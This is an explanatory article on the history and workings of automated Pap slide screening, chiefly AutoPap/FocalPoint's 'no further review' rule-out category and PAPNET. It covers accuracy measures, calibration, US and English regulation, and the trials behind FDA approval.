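# Automated cervical cytology screening and the "no further review" slide category

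## Reading Pap slides, and why laboratories wanted machines to do it

Automated cervical cytology screening uses imaging machines to help read Pap slides, which are glass slides of stained cells from the cervix that laboratories search for signs of cancer or the changes that come before it. Two machines dominate its history. The ThinPrep Imaging System picks out small areas of each slide for a person to look at. AutoPap, later called FocalPoint, ranks whole slides by how likely they are to contain abnormal cells. From 1998, American laboratories could file the lowest-ranked slides, up to a quarter of the total, as negative without anyone looking at them. This category, called "no further review" (NFR), is an early example of automated rule-out, in which a machine classifies a case as negative and no person needs to review it.

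George Papanicolaou reported cancer cells in vaginal smears in 1928, and in 1941 he and the gynecologist Herbert Traut described the smear as a way of finding cancers of the uterus and cervix. Cervical cancer suits screening because it usually develops slowly, through precancerous stages that doctors can treat. By the 1990s the American death rate from invasive cervical cancer had fallen by 70%, according to *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a 1997 CDC guide.

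### A few cells among many thousands

A clinician takes the sample with a spatula or brush, and the laboratory stains it so that the cells show up under a microscope. A cytoscreener (called a cytotechnologist in the United States) reads the slide first. Cytoscreeners are trained laboratory workers and usually not doctors. They move across the slide one field of view (the small area visible through the microscope) at a time, looking for cells whose nuclei are too large, irregular in outline or coarse in texture. A pathologist then judges whatever looks abnormal. If nothing does, the cytoscreener's negative result is generally final.

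In *The Papanicolaou Test for Cervical Cancer Detection*, a critical survey, the New York pathologist Koss (1989) wrote that a smear holds 50,000 to 300,000 cells and that a careful reader must view every one. Each slide takes at least five minutes, and the reader needs a ten-minute break after each hour. In theory, a cytoscreener could read 90 slides a day. Koss thought few people could do so properly and favored a limit of 50 cases, though he admitted that no controlled study supported the figure.

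Nearly all of those slides are normal. In England in 2008–9, about 6.7% of the 3.6 million women screened had an abnormal result (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, *MAVARIC*, 2011). In the large Manchester trial of automated reading described in that report, 3.6% of results were borderline, 2.4% showed mild abnormality and 1.22% showed moderate or severe abnormality. At those rates, a cytoscreener reading 50 slides a day would see three or four abnormal ones each day, most of them minor, and perhaps three a week with moderate or severe abnormality.

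Even then, Koss noted, many precancerous lesions and some cancers leave only a few cells on the slide, with changes that look trivial. Screeners' attention also drifts. Casper and Clarke's history of the test, *Making the Pap Smear into the 'Right Tool' for the Job* (1998), quotes the cytologist Ruth Graham's 1956 warning that it was easy to move the slide along while thinking of something else "and never really see any of the cells." As of Koss's survey, nobody had properly measured how much accuracy falls toward the end of a shift.

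A false negative can also arise before the slide reaches the laboratory. In a sampling miss, the woman has a lesion but none of its cells are on the slide, because the lesion is small or hard to reach, or because the cells stayed on the spatula. In a reading miss, the abnormal cells are on the slide but the laboratory fails to recognize them. A better reader, human or machine, can reduce only reading misses, because a laboratory can't tell from a slide of normal cells whether the cervix was also normal.

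CDC illustrates how to estimate reading misses with a laboratory that reads 1,000 slides and finds 20 positives, then rereads the other 980 and finds five more. Its false-negative rate is 5 out of 25, or 20%, about the level at which CDC thought a laboratory needed investigating. The lowest rate achievable by manual reading was an estimated 5%. Casper and Clarke cite false-negative rates of 15% to 40% for the test as a whole.

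Repeat testing makes up for some of this. CDC calculates that if a laboratory misses a lesion 25% of the time, the chance of missing it in three yearly tests in a row is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%. That assumes the misses are independent, which seems optimistic for a lesion that sheds few cells every year.

### From a grade to a tissue result

A Pap result is a grade, not a diagnosis. It determines who goes on to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification during which the clinician can take a biopsy. A pathologist then grades the tissue. Precancer in tissue is called cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN) and is graded from 1 to 3. British and American laboratories grade the cells differently, and the two systems match only approximately.

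| American cytology grade | British cytology grade (later name) | Closest tissue result |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | No CIN |
| ASCUS (uncertain) | Borderline | No fixed counterpart |
| LSIL (low-grade) | Mild dyskaryosis (low-grade dyskaryosis) | CIN1 |
| HSIL (high-grade) | Moderate dyskaryosis (high-grade, moderate) | CIN2 |
| HSIL (high-grade) | Severe dyskaryosis (high-grade, severe) | CIN3 |
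| Squamous cell carcinoma | Suspected invasive squamous cell carcinoma | Invasive cancer |

A plus sign means "or worse", so HSIL+ includes high-grade changes and cancer. In tissue samples, CIN2+ is the usual threshold for treatment, so most of the better trials count cases of CIN2+ or CIN3+.

In the Manchester trial, every woman with a high-grade result went to colposcopy. Women with borderline or mild results first had a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes virtually all cervical cancer, and went to colposcopy only if it was positive. England has since switched to testing for the virus first.

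Missing a low-grade slide is usually less serious than missing a high-grade one, because low-grade lesions are more likely to go away untreated. *The Papanicolaou Smear* (1996), a review for family doctors, reports that mild dysplasia, an older name for CIN1, regressed in 57% of cases and progressed to invasive cancer in 1%. Severe dysplasia or carcinoma in situ regressed in 32% and progressed in 12%. The underlying studies varied widely, with progression rates for the severe group ranging from 0% to 75%, so the ordering of the two groups is more reliable than the exact percentages.

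### Four measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test picks out. Suppose 20 women in a group have CIN2+ and a laboratory flags the slides of 16. Its sensitivity is 80%. (Specificity is the counterpart: the share of women without the disease whom the test correctly leaves alone.)

Sensitivity can't be calculated without knowing how many women have the disease, and in screening nobody knows this. Researchers therefore often use relative sensitivity, the number of cases one method detects divided by the number another detects in the same women. If manual reading detects 40 cases of CIN2+ and machine-assisted reading of the same slides detects 36, the relative sensitivity of machine-assisted reading is 36/40, or 0.90. This helps in choosing between the two methods, but it doesn't show what share of all cases either one detects, because the ratio would be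 the same whether the women had 45 cases or 80.

Negative predictive value is the share of slides called negative that come from women without the disease. If a laboratory calls 1,000 slides negative and five of the women have CIN2+, the value is 99.5%. This measure is the one most likely to mislead in a debate about clearing slides by machine, because when disease is rare it can be high even if many cases are missed. If 1% of women have CIN2+ and a laboratory files a random quarter of all slides as negative, the negative predictive value will be about 99%, but the laboratory will miss about a quarter of the cases.

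In 1993 federal inspectors found substantial deficiencies at a hospital laboratory in Rhode Island. The hospital arranged a second reading of almost 30,000 slides, and CDC reports that it confirmed the laboratory's results in 99.4% of cases. A second reading also confirms more than 99% of negatives in ordinary laboratories, so such a figure is of little use for distinguishing a bad laboratory from a good one.

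Koss describes a small experiment closer to rule-out. Andrew Ricci, an exceptionally gifted cytotechnologist, sorted 4,046 adequate cases at no more than two minutes a smear and set aside 3,484 as normal. Routine reading later found five serious abnormalities among them, so more than 99.8% of the "normal" pile was normal. But three of the five were abnormalities of the cervix, and the pile Ricci had marked for a closer look held only 17 precancerous lesions of the cervix, so by that count he missed three in 20. With so few cases and one unusual reader, the miss rate itself means little, but it gives a very different picture of the result from the 99.8% figure.

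Verification bias arises when only people who test positive get the definitive examination. Suppose 20 women in 1,000 have CIN2+. A laboratory flags 40 slides, the clinic examines those 40 women, and biopsies confirm 15 cases. The other five cases are among the 960 women who were not examined. The clinic's records therefore show a sensitivity of 100% (15 of 15), but the true sensitivity is 75% (15 of 20). Adding a second reading method helps only where the two methods disagree, because a case that both miss never reaches the clinic. CDC's false-negative rate is similarly limited because it counts only the misses that a second reading catches.

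### Checks on the human reader

American laboratories were double-checking their negative slides long before machines arrived. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) licensed laboratories for interstate business only if they reread 10% of their negatives. Koss thought this a very poor control, partly because each laboratory could choose which slides to reread. The CDC's example laboratory had five missed slides among 980 negatives. Even a random 10% of those negatives would contain only half a missed slide on average, and more often than not would contain none.

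In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* and other newspapers described what critics called "Pap mills". Casper and Clarke write that staff at these cut-price laboratories often read 200 or more slides a day, were paid by the slide and sometimes took slides home. Walt Bogdanich's *Journal* series on faulty laboratory testing won a Pulitzer Prize the next year (the Pulitzer Prizes' *Walt Bogdanich*). The Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears*, from 1988, described the case of Loretta Embree. Three laboratories had reported her tests as normal over four years before a fourth found the abnormality.

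Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). The current federal rule, published in the eCFR, limits each person to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. Under the rule, this is an absolute maximum, not a target, and supervisors must set a personal limit for each reader and review it every six months. Reading 100 slides in eight hours without breaks allows 4.8 minutes per slide, slightly less than Koss considered the minimum for careful work. In New York, *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026), from the state's public-health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center, would allow 80 gynecologic slides a day.

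CLIA kept the 10% rescreen and made it stricter. The sample must now include women at higher than average risk as well as randomly chosen cases, and the laboratory must finish the second reading before it reports the results. When a woman is found to have a high-grade lesion, the laboratory must also re-examine her negative slides from the previous five years. Inspections helped enforce the law. CDC reports that regulators closed ten cytology laboratories between 1992 and 1994, less than 1% of those with certificates.

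Britain checked more slides but spent less time on each. Under the guidelines that Kitchener and colleagues describe, every slide that the first reader called negative or inadequate got a rapid review, a second look at the whole slide lasting about 90 seconds. Senior staff examined anything suspicious. Britain limited screeners' time rather than the number of slides they read, allowing five hours at the microscope in any 24, with a complete break at least every two hours. For every 100 negative slides, the British method takes about 150 minutes of checking. The American method takes about 50 minutes because it rechecks only 10 of the slides, at five minutes each, and the other 90 are read once.

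### What laboratories wanted from a machine

Laboratories did not have enough staff for all this work. Koss predicted an acute shortage of cytotechnologists if the big laboratories cut their workloads to 50 slides a day. The pay was modest, and many of the best people burned out and left. Casper and Clarke note that *Working Woman* magazine put the job on its 1990 list of the ten worst for women, citing stress and low pay. Mistakes were also becoming expensive. By 1996, according to Citeline's trade-press article *Smear Campaign*, misread Pap slides were among the more common reasons for malpractice suits against laboratories. Laboratories would have been eager to buy a machine that took over some of the normal slides or caught some of the misses.

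Engineers had been trying for nearly three decades to build a machine that could read Pap slides, mostly without success. Casper and Clarke report that as late as 1989, a council of the American Medical Association saw no practical way to automate the test. One obstacle was the conventional slide. The clinician smears the sample straight onto the glass, which leaves cells in uneven layers and clumps, with blood and mucus hiding some of them. A person can refocus or make allowances, but an image-analysis program has to find the edge of each nucleus before it can measure anything, and overlapping cells make that harder.

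In liquid-based cytology, the clinician rinses the sample into a vial of preservative, and the laboratory either filters the cells onto the glass (ThinPrep) or concentrates them in a centrifuge first (SurePath). The cells form a thin, fairly even circle, 20 mm across for ThinPrep and about 12.5 mm for SurePath, whereas a conventional smear can cover most of the slide. Khalbuss, Pantanowitz and Parwani (2011), in *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology*, cite this small area and its uniform staining as the advantage for imaging.

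The new slides also helped human readers. In an English pilot, the share of samples too poor to read fell from 7–8% to around 1%, and the whole United Kingdom had switched by 2008. It is less clear whether the new slides reveal more disease. Later trials and pooled analyses found no significant difference in the detection of CIN2 and CIN3.

However, engineers could not wait for better slides. Casper and Clarke write that by the late 1960s engineers already required any automated reader to be compatible with existing ways of collecting cells, because so much medical practice had grown up around the smear. The first machines approved in the United States, in the 1990s, therefore worked on conventional slides.

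## How AutoPap and FocalPoint rank slides and clear the lowest

NeoPath, founded in Redmond, Washington, in 1989, built one of those first machines, the AutoPap 300 QC, to recheck slides that people had already read. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it on September 29, 1995, according to the agency's record, *Premarket Approval (PMA)*. NeoPath then changed the software and applied for approval to use the machine for the first reading as well. The Dark Report (1998), a newsletter for laboratory managers, reports that Japan approved this use in March 1997. The FDA approved it on May 5, 1998, and the product became the AutoPap Primary Screening System.

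AutoPap's later names reflect changes of owner. By 2002 it belonged to TriPath Imaging of North Carolina. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2009) lists it as the BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler, from BD Diagnostics-TriPath, and the FDA's record still lists BD as the holder. A related product, the FocalPoint GS, also guides the person reading the slide to particular fields of view.

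NeoPath's patents describe the design in detail. The company first filed them in 1994, before it revised the software for primary screening, so the machine that laboratories bought in 1998 may have differed in places from the one described.

### From glass to measurements

Laboratory staff load the slides, and the machine reads each barcode. A sensor then touches the glass to measure how the surface lies, and a motorized stage moves the slide under a microscope fitted with video cameras.

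The first scan is at low magnification (4×). *Cytological slide scoring apparatus* (Lee, Wilhelm and colleagues, 1999) describes a design in which the computer divides each low-power image into areas the size of one high-power field of view. It ranks every area twice, once for the likelihood of isolated abnormal cells and once for the likelihood of cell groups worth analyzing. These rankings set the order of the second scan, at 20×. The machine avoids blank areas, air bubbles, the edges of the coverslip and sheets of cells too thick to analyze. Koss wanted a human reader to view every cell on the slide, but AutoPap looks closely only at selected fields, so it can miss a lesion if the first scan passes over the cells.

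At 20× magnification, the software removes objects that are the wrong size, uses differences in brightness to outline the rest, and checks that the outlines look like nuclei. It then measures each object's features, such as area, perimeter, shape, density and texture, and compares them with those of already identified objects.

Three programs do this work, because abnormal cells don't always lie on their own:

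- The single-cell program handles separate nuclei and sorts them into normal cells, intermediate cells (a common normal type), artifacts and potentially abnormal cells.
- The group program looks for clusters. It tries to tell abnormal clusters from harmless ones, such as cells from the cervical canal, which also tend to bunch together.
- The thick-group program deals with clumps so dense that individual nuclei are hard to make out. Its only answers are "abnormal" and "other".

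The software then combines the results for each field. For example, it counts the suspicious groups that share a field with suspicious single cells. It separately checks the image for stripes, which dirt on the coverslip can cause.

NeoPath's engineers trained these programs on images that cytotechnologists had labeled. The main difficulty was that normal cells far outnumber abnormal ones. According to the patent, an abnormal slide may hold more than 100,000 normal cells and as few as 10 abnormal ones. A program that wrongly flagged one normal cell in 1,000 would flag more than 100 normal cells on such a slide, over ten times the number of abnormal cells.

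The engineers trained the classifiers in stages. They built a first classifier, ran it on the machine, collected the objects it got wrong and trained the next classifier on those. The patent's rule of thumb is that another stage is worthwhile if a classifier picks up more than about 60% of the objects of interest. Below about 50%, further stages are difficult to develop, and the engineers should improve the existing classifier or accept its limits.

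### One score for the whole slide

After the scans, the central computer pools the results from all the fields. Another classifier, trained on slides with known diagnoses, turns them into a single score. According to Pantanowitz and colleagues, the score ranges from 0 to 1.0 and is higher for slides more likely to contain a significant abnormality.

The score depends on how the cells look, and harmless changes can look suspicious, so a score of 0.2 doesn't mean a 20% chance of disease. In *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors*, Vassilakos, Petignat and colleagues (2002) ran AutoPap on slides from a laboratory in Geneva and noted that benign changes could push a slide into the high-scoring group. They also tested an unselected sample of 909 women for HPV and found it about as often in women with high-scoring slides (9.8%) as in those with low-scoring ones (9.3%). A low score is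 therefore little help in telling whether a woman carries the virus, but this isn't a failure of the machine, because many infected women have no abnormal cells.

The patent describes several other scores. One estimates the number of squamous cells, the flat cells that cover the outer cervix. Another estimates whether the slide includes cells from the cervical canal, a partial sign that the clinician sampled the right place. A suitability score determines whether the other scores can be trusted. For example, if the staining measure ranged from 3 to 4 across all the training slides, the machine would reject a new slide that measured 2 because it falls outside that range, even if its cells looked normal.

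NeoPath aimed for AutoPap to reject no more than 5% of slides from a laboratory working under suitable conditions. In Geneva, AutoPap failed to qualify 977 of 9,665 slides (10.1%). Human readers had found abnormalities on 12 of the 977, including one high-grade lesion. Abnormalities were less common on these slides than on those AutoPap did process (1.2% against 4.1%), but a laboratory can't treat a failed scan as a negative result.

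### What the laboratory gets back

At the end of a run, the machine prints a report listing each slide's category. Staff use it to pull the slides that still need human review.

| Output | What it means | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| No further review (NFR) | The score is below the cut-off | Reports the slide as negative and archives it unread |
| Review, quintiles 1 to 5 | The slide needs a human reading; quintile 1 has the highest scores | A cytoscreener reads the slide |
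| Quality-control review | The machine has selected the slide for a second check | Someone reads the slide a second time |
| Process review | The machine could not analyze the slide reliably | Staff look for the cause and read the slide by hand |
| Rerun | The scan failed, but another attempt may work | Staff put the slide through again |

The cytoscreener still reads the slides in every quintile, but she knows from the quintile how suspicious a slide is before she starts, so she can spend more time on those most likely to be abnormal. Oncology NEWS International's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy*, from 1998, presented this as one of the system's advantages. The obvious risk is that she will also take less care with quintile 5. The quintiles are also relative. Quintile 1 is the top fifth of the slides the machine sends for review, and in a healthy population most of that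 fifth will still be normal.

### A thousand slides under the 1998 label

According to the FDA's entry for the 1998 approval, *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, the system "identifies up to 25% of successfully processed slides as requiring no further review." This wording allowed laboratories to leave those slides unread. The system also selects at least 15% of all successfully processed slides for a second manual review.

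For 1,000 successfully processed slides, this means:

- The laboratory may archive up to 250 as negative with no human reading.
- Cytoscreeners must read at least 750, or about 150 in each quintile.
- At least 150 slides get a second reading.

That makes at least 900 human readings. Without the machine, a laboratory would read all 1,000 slides and then reread 10% of its negatives under the federal rule. If 950 were negative, it would do 1,095 readings. So clearing a quarter of the slides reduces readings by only about 18%, because the label requires more rechecking than the federal rule does.

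The saving is even smaller as a share of all slides received. At Geneva's failure rate, a laboratory would have to load about 1,112 slides to get 1,000 successful scans, so the 250 cleared slides would be 22% of those loaded.

Accounts differ over which slides make up the 15%. Pantanowitz and colleagues say it is 15% of the qualifying negative cases. The Dark Report, writing before the approval, expected the rechecks to cover both the cleared slides and the rest. In the label, the figure is 15% of all successfully processed slides. But the label's phrase "second manual review" implies that a person has already read the slide, which would exclude the cleared ones. On that reading, the rechecks could catch human misses among the 750 but not the machine's misses among the 250.

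NeoPath's chief executive, Alan Nelson, told The Dark Report that the company had made a strategic decision not to request the highest "no further review" rate it thought AutoPap could handle. He expected to win approval for higher rates as the software improved.

### Slides the label kept out

The 1998 label covered only conventional smears. The machine was intended to detect squamous carcinoma, adenocarcinoma (cancer of the gland cells) and their usual precursors. Trained staff had to run it under a qualified supervisor. Most importantly, the label excluded slides the laboratory designated as "high risk".

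According to NeoPath's product insert, cited in Oncology NEWS International, a slide is high risk if the clinician has asked for special handling because of a specified concern, such as an earlier abnormal result, a previous diagnosis of HPV, dysplasia or HIV, or postmenopausal or vaginal bleeding. A slide is also high risk if the laboratory's own procedures single it out for closer screening.

This exclusion makes sense because the scores in NeoPath's patent come from images, with no input from the woman's medical history. A woman with unexplained bleeding may have cancer even if her slide looks unremarkable, and only the laboratory can act on that information. If the clinician leaves the history off the request form, or the earlier abnormal result is in another laboratory's files, the laboratory won't know to exclude the slide and will process it with the others.

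The exclusion also affects how to interpret later results, because removing women at higher risk would raise the negative predictive value of the cleared group even if the machine were no better at recognizing abnormal cells.

In 2001 the FDA extended the approval to liquid-based slides made with AutoCyte Prep, which BD now sells as SurePath. The extended approval keeps the 25% ceiling, the 15% second review and the high-risk exclusion, according to the text reproduced in PubAnnotation, an online collection of annotated documents.

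### Whether the cut-off is a score or a share

FocalPoint clears slides that score below a fixed threshold, up to a ceiling of 25% of slides. The threshold prevents it from clearing the lowest quarter of a batch regardless of how abnormal those slides are, and the ceiling limits how many it clears when many score low. The clearest account is *Implementation of 'No Further Review' (NFR) using the BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler* (2013), a guide for English laboratories by Denton, Nuttall and colleagues. The English screening program withdrew the guide in 2020.

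Before a laboratory uses the machine on real cases, the machine sets a score threshold from at least 1,000 consecutive slides prepared there. Staff also record the usual share of cleared slides for reference (23% in the guide's example). After that, the machine clears every slide in a batch that scores below the threshold, unless those slides make up more than 25% of the batch, in which case it clears only the lowest-scoring 25%. A person reviews the rest, which are labeled "supplemental review" slides.

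Take three batches of 200 slides, with a threshold that normally clears 23%:

| Batch | Slides below the threshold | Cleared | Sent to supplemental review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Usual mix | 46 | 46 | 0 |
| Higher scores than usual | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Lower scores than usual | 64 | 50 | 14 |

In the second batch, the machine doesn't clear another 16 or 20 slides just to meet a quota. This is the main advantage of using a threshold. When a laboratory receives more abnormal slides than usual, more of them should score above the threshold and go to a person.

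English laboratories, however, had the threshold recalibrated at least monthly, again on 1,000 consecutive slides. If recalibration restores the same 23%, as the guide's reference figure suggests, the threshold is a fixed score from day to day but acts more like a fixed share of slides over the longer run. A modest change in disease prevalence has little effect. If abnormal slides rose from 5% to 10% of the total and all scored high, the old threshold would clear about 218 slides in 1,000 instead of 230. Recalibration would then clear about 12 more, which a person would otherwise have read.

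### Why the threshold has to move

A permanent threshold, though simpler, would behave differently in different laboratories. *Method for cytological system dynamic normalization* (Lee, Nelson and colleagues, 1997) explains that normal slides with darker staining tend to get higher scores. Staining varies between laboratories and between batches in the same laboratory. The women screened also differ. For example, slides from a sexually transmitted disease clinic include more abnormal cases, and even the normal slides show more inflammation.

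The danger for rule-out is a change that lowers scores. If a new batch of stain came out paler, abnormal slides could fall below the threshold along with the normal ones. The 25% ceiling would limit how many slides the machine cleared, but it couldn't ensure that those slides were normal.

NeoPath's patent proposes a way to track changes in staining without merely tracking changes in disease. The laboratory first supplies 300 normal and 200 abnormal slides from its archive. In the patent's example, the machine sets its main threshold so that 81% of the normal slides fall below it, and a second, higher threshold that only the top 10% of normal slides exceed. The 81% is far above the 25% in the label, and the example's default settings are for quality-control use.

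The machine then adjusts the main threshold after each suitable slide, using up to 2,100 recent ones. The latest 300 count four times each, the 600 before them twice and the 1,200 before those once, so that each group has equal weight. The machine leaves out slides above the higher threshold, so a run of plainly abnormal slides shouldn't raise the main threshold and make it easier for others to pass.

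A further check compares the share of slides above the higher line with the share expected from calibration. If the expected share is 10%, the machine keeps the line where it is as long as the actual share is between 9.5% and 10.5%. Outside that range it adjusts the line, and below 8% or above 12% it calls for a complete recalibration. The English guide describes monthly recalibration but doesn't mention adjustment after every slide, so BD's machine may not have used this scheme in full.

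### Looking after the calibration

In practice, much of the protection came from laboratory staff. The English rules required a laboratory to recalibrate after changing its stain settings, coverslip procedure or mounting material, and it couldn't clear slides prepared the new way until it had done so. Two laboratories that merged had to recalibrate on 1,000 slides from both sites. Laboratories couldn't take short-term contracts to clear another laboratory's backlog, because the other laboratory's slides couldn't be included in the calibration.

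Denton and colleagues also required staff to spread work from different sources randomly across runs. A batch of mostly high-risk samples would differ from the population used to set the threshold, yet the machine could still clear up to a quarter of it. Only women aged 25 to 64 were eligible, since abnormalities are more common in younger women. Publicity had once caused a sudden rise in attendance among women in a particularly high-risk age group. If that happened again, the laboratory was to request urgent recalibration.

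Staff checked the share of cleared slides after every run and reported any variation of more than 5% to the distributor. They could not report slides as negative based on the machine's result until the problem was resolved. If supplemental reviews exceeded 5% of the last 1,000 slides, the software raised an alarm and automatically calculated a new threshold, but did not put it into use.

England had looser rules than the United States about which women's slides the machine could clear. After the Manchester trial, in which Kitchener and colleagues judged the "no further review" category very reliable, the guide allowed samples from colposcopy clinics and from women with earlier abnormal results. But the machine replaced only the first reading, and a person still had to give each slide a rapid review, or a similar quick look before the scan.

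That quick look could also catch slides with too few cells. Pantanowitz and colleagues say FocalPoint can identify inadequate samples, but the English guide warned that some of these slides could still end up in the NFR category. A nearly empty slide has few abnormal cells for the machine to find, but a person can spot the problem in seconds.

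## The approval of 1998 and the study behind it

AutoPap entered American laboratories as a second reader. According to FDA's *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996), the version approved in September 1995, the AutoPap 300 QC, could recheck only slides that a cytoscreener had already called normal and adequate. It did not replace the separate rereading of slides from high-risk women. Because a person had read every slide first, the worst the machine could do was fail to catch that person's mistake. A machine that reads slides first and archives them without human review can introduce new errors, and NeoPath needed a new trial and nearly two years of review before the FDA allowed this use.

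NeoPath originally wanted to automate the whole reading of a slide. Citeline reported in 1996 that the company had settled for a quality-control machine, at least at first, because FDA policy kept shifting. NeoPath had also nearly run out of cash at least twice. But machines that only rechecked slides were hard to sell. Edward Kaufman, national medical director of SmithKline Beecham's laboratories, pointed out that the new machines raised costs because they only supplemented existing work. A machine could save a laboratory money only if it reduced the number of slides that people had to read.

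### Two machines for rechecking slides

Laboratories that didn't use a machine reread 10% of their negative slides, chosen partly at random. The AutoPap 300 QC scanned all of a laboratory's negative slides, and people reread the ones with the highest scores. In March 1996 the Health Care Financing Administration, which enforced the federal laboratory rules, confirmed that laboratories could use the machine's selection in place of the random selection.

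The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee's *Summary Report* (1996) gives the results that Tom Anderson presented for AutoPap that month. In an evaluation of 12,000 slides, the machine picked out 34% of the false negatives that a complete manual recheck had found, and more than half of those with low-grade changes or worse. A random tenth of the slides would contain only about a tenth of the false negatives, so the machine could be a large improvement over random rechecking even if it missed nearly half of the important ones.

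Those figures are weak evidence of how well the machine would perform as a first reader. Picking out the few most suspicious slides is a different task from setting aside the least suspicious quarter, and a machine could be good at one and mediocre at the other. Missing an abnormal slide in the recheck leaves an existing false negative uncorrected, whereas archiving one as a first reader can create a false negative that a person might have avoided.

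The other machine was PAPNET, made by Neuromedical Systems of Suffern, New York, and approved in November 1995. It used a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to choose the 128 most suspicious images from each slide. The laboratory shipped its slides to one of the company's scanning centers and got them back in three to five working days, with the images on a digital tape. A cytoscreener looked through the images on a monitor and went back to the microscope if anything seemed wrong.

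PAPNET never called a slide normal. Jack Henneman, an executive at the company that made it, said that a human should make the final diagnosis, and according to The Dark Report, this set the company apart from its main competitor. The difference was smaller than this suggests, because a cytoscreener who looked at 128 normal images and stopped there had left most of the slide unread. When laboratories used PAPNET only for rechecking, someone had already read the whole slide, but that would not be the case if PAPNET did the first reading.

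The Spokesman-Review's *Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet* reported early results from Neuromedical in which PAPNET caught 517 of 534 abnormal smears, or 97%, in a test of 1,247. But nearly half of the smears in the test were abnormal, compared with perhaps one in 15 in ordinary screening, and a reader who expects an abnormality on every second slide is unlikely to lose concentration. The company also reported finding abnormalities on 4.8% of smears that laboratories had called normal. It estimated that adding PAPNET would raise the number of positives by 30%.

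Members of the federal committee had doubts about both companies' figures. Biopsies had confirmed only some of the supposed false negatives, and a large share were ASCUS, the uncertain grade. One member objected that Neuromedical should not claim PAPNET was more accurate than a full manual recheck without comparing the two, since much of the gain might come simply from having someone look again.

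Timothy O'Leary and colleagues at the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology got a less favorable result when they used PAPNET on 5,478 smears that technicians had judged normal in 1994 and 1995. According to an Associated Press story that The Dark Report reprinted, they found six slides with unusual cells, and a panel of experts judged that none showed even precancer. At Neuromedical's rate of 4.8%, there would have been about 263 abnormal slides. The women were military personnel and dependents who usually had yearly tests, so there was less disease to find, and the laboratory may have been unusually good. Still, a more than fortyfold difference suggests that the benefit of rechecking depended heavily on who had read the slides first and on what counted as abnormal.

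### What became of PAPNET

Neuromedical tried to create demand among women, who would pay about $35 for the extra check. In February 1996 the College of American Pathologists complained to the FDA that the company was exaggerating the problem of false negatives to frighten women into asking for PAPNET. The college feared that some women would lose faith in the Pap test and stop having it. The strategy failed commercially. Neuromedical's shares fell from $24 in January 1996 to less than $3 two years later, and the company began preparing to seek approval for first reading.

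Researchers outside the United States were already testing PAPNET in that role. Willis, Barton and colleagues (2005), in *Cervical screening programmes*, a review for Britain's health service, found only two studies of any automated reader that met all their criteria for measuring accuracy. Both tested PAPNET, and their results differed.

The Dutch study used 6,063 old slides, including 325 from women with CIN3+, and followed women with negative smears for seven years. Readers using PAPNET gave at least a low-grade result to 61.5% of the CIN3+ cases, compared with 63.4% for ordinary reading. The difference, about six women, could easily be due to chance. In the Costa Rican study of 7,323 women, readers using PAPNET classified 49.1% of the high-grade cases as high-grade, compared with 67.5% for manual readers.

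However, the Costa Rican result may have more to do with the readers than with the machine. PAPNET's readers reported an abnormal result (ASCUS or worse) in 86.0% of the same high-grade cases, compared with 79.8% for manual reading. They seem to have noticed at least as many abnormal slides but graded them lower. An American screener reviewed the PAPNET images, while Costa Rican staff did the manual reading, and the two countries may have applied the grades differently.

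PAPNET did save time. In PRISMATIC, an English trial, it cut the average time per slide from 10.4 minutes to 3.9.

The best evidence on PAPNET came from Finland, where the national screening program randomized women rather than comparing readings of the same slides. Nieminen, Kotaniemi and colleagues describe the trial in *A randomised public-health trial on automation-assisted screening for cervical cancer in Finland*. It was built into routine screening, with about 160,000 invitations a year. This let researchers count cancers, which they could not do by comparing slide grades.

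*Cervical cancer patterns with automation-assisted and conventional cytological screening* (Anttila, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2010) reports on 503,391 women invited for screening between 1999 and 2003. A third were assigned to automation-assisted screening and the rest to conventional reading. After an average follow-up of 6.3 years, the risk of cervical cancer was the same in both groups, with a relative risk of 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.29). The result is reassuring, but cervical cancer is so rare in Finland that the study could not rule out a risk about a quarter higher or lower with automation.

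Counting cancers among women whose test was negative is a more direct check on missed disease. The relative risk was 1.08, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.51. Again there is no sign of harm, though the uncertainty is wider. The trial also can't show whether archiving slides unseen is safe, because a person looked at PAPNET's images from every slide.

PAPNET did not stay on the market long enough to benefit from this evidence. By 2002, according to Willis and colleagues, the only automated reader for sale was a version of AutoPap.

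### The refusal of 1996

On June 6, 1996, just over eight months after its first approval, NeoPath applied to use AutoPap for first reading. It wanted AutoPap to replace human readers for the third of smears it considered easiest to classify as normal. The FDA's outside advisers voted 8–1 against the request that September, according to the Roanoke Times' *Pap results not left up to computers* (1996).

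NeoPath's main evidence was a study of 700 specimens in which human readers missed 173 abnormal slides and the machine missed 37. NeoPath must have used a heavily selected set, because 700 ordinary screening slides would contain only about 50 abnormal ones. If it chose many of the slides because people had previously misread them, human readers were bound to do badly. The advisers needed to know how the machine and human readers would compare in routine screening, and they couldn't learn that from this study.

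They also objected that NeoPath had not proved the machine as good as people at finding precancerous changes, although they accepted that it was good at detecting one type of cervical cancer. Much of the purpose of screening is to find precancerous changes before they become cancer.

O'Leary, who chaired the panel, worried that an error of 1 or 2 percent across 60 million smears a year would be "a whole lot of additional mistakes." That would be 600,000 to 1.2 million errors a year. If the machine cleared only a third of the smears, the same error rate would produce 200,000 to 400,000. Only errors that people reading the same slides would have avoided would be additional, and nobody yet had a good estimate of how many that was.

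The panel therefore asked for prospective studies comparing AutoPap with conventional reading, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. In a prospective study, the laboratory takes slides as they come in, so the company can't choose slides that suit its machine.

### New data and a unanimous vote

Medtech Insight's *In Brief* reported that NeoPath amended its application in August 1997 with prospective data from about 31,500 slides. The amended plan reduced the share of slides that AutoPap could clear from about a third to a maximum of a quarter, and it included targeted rechecking of slides that people had read.

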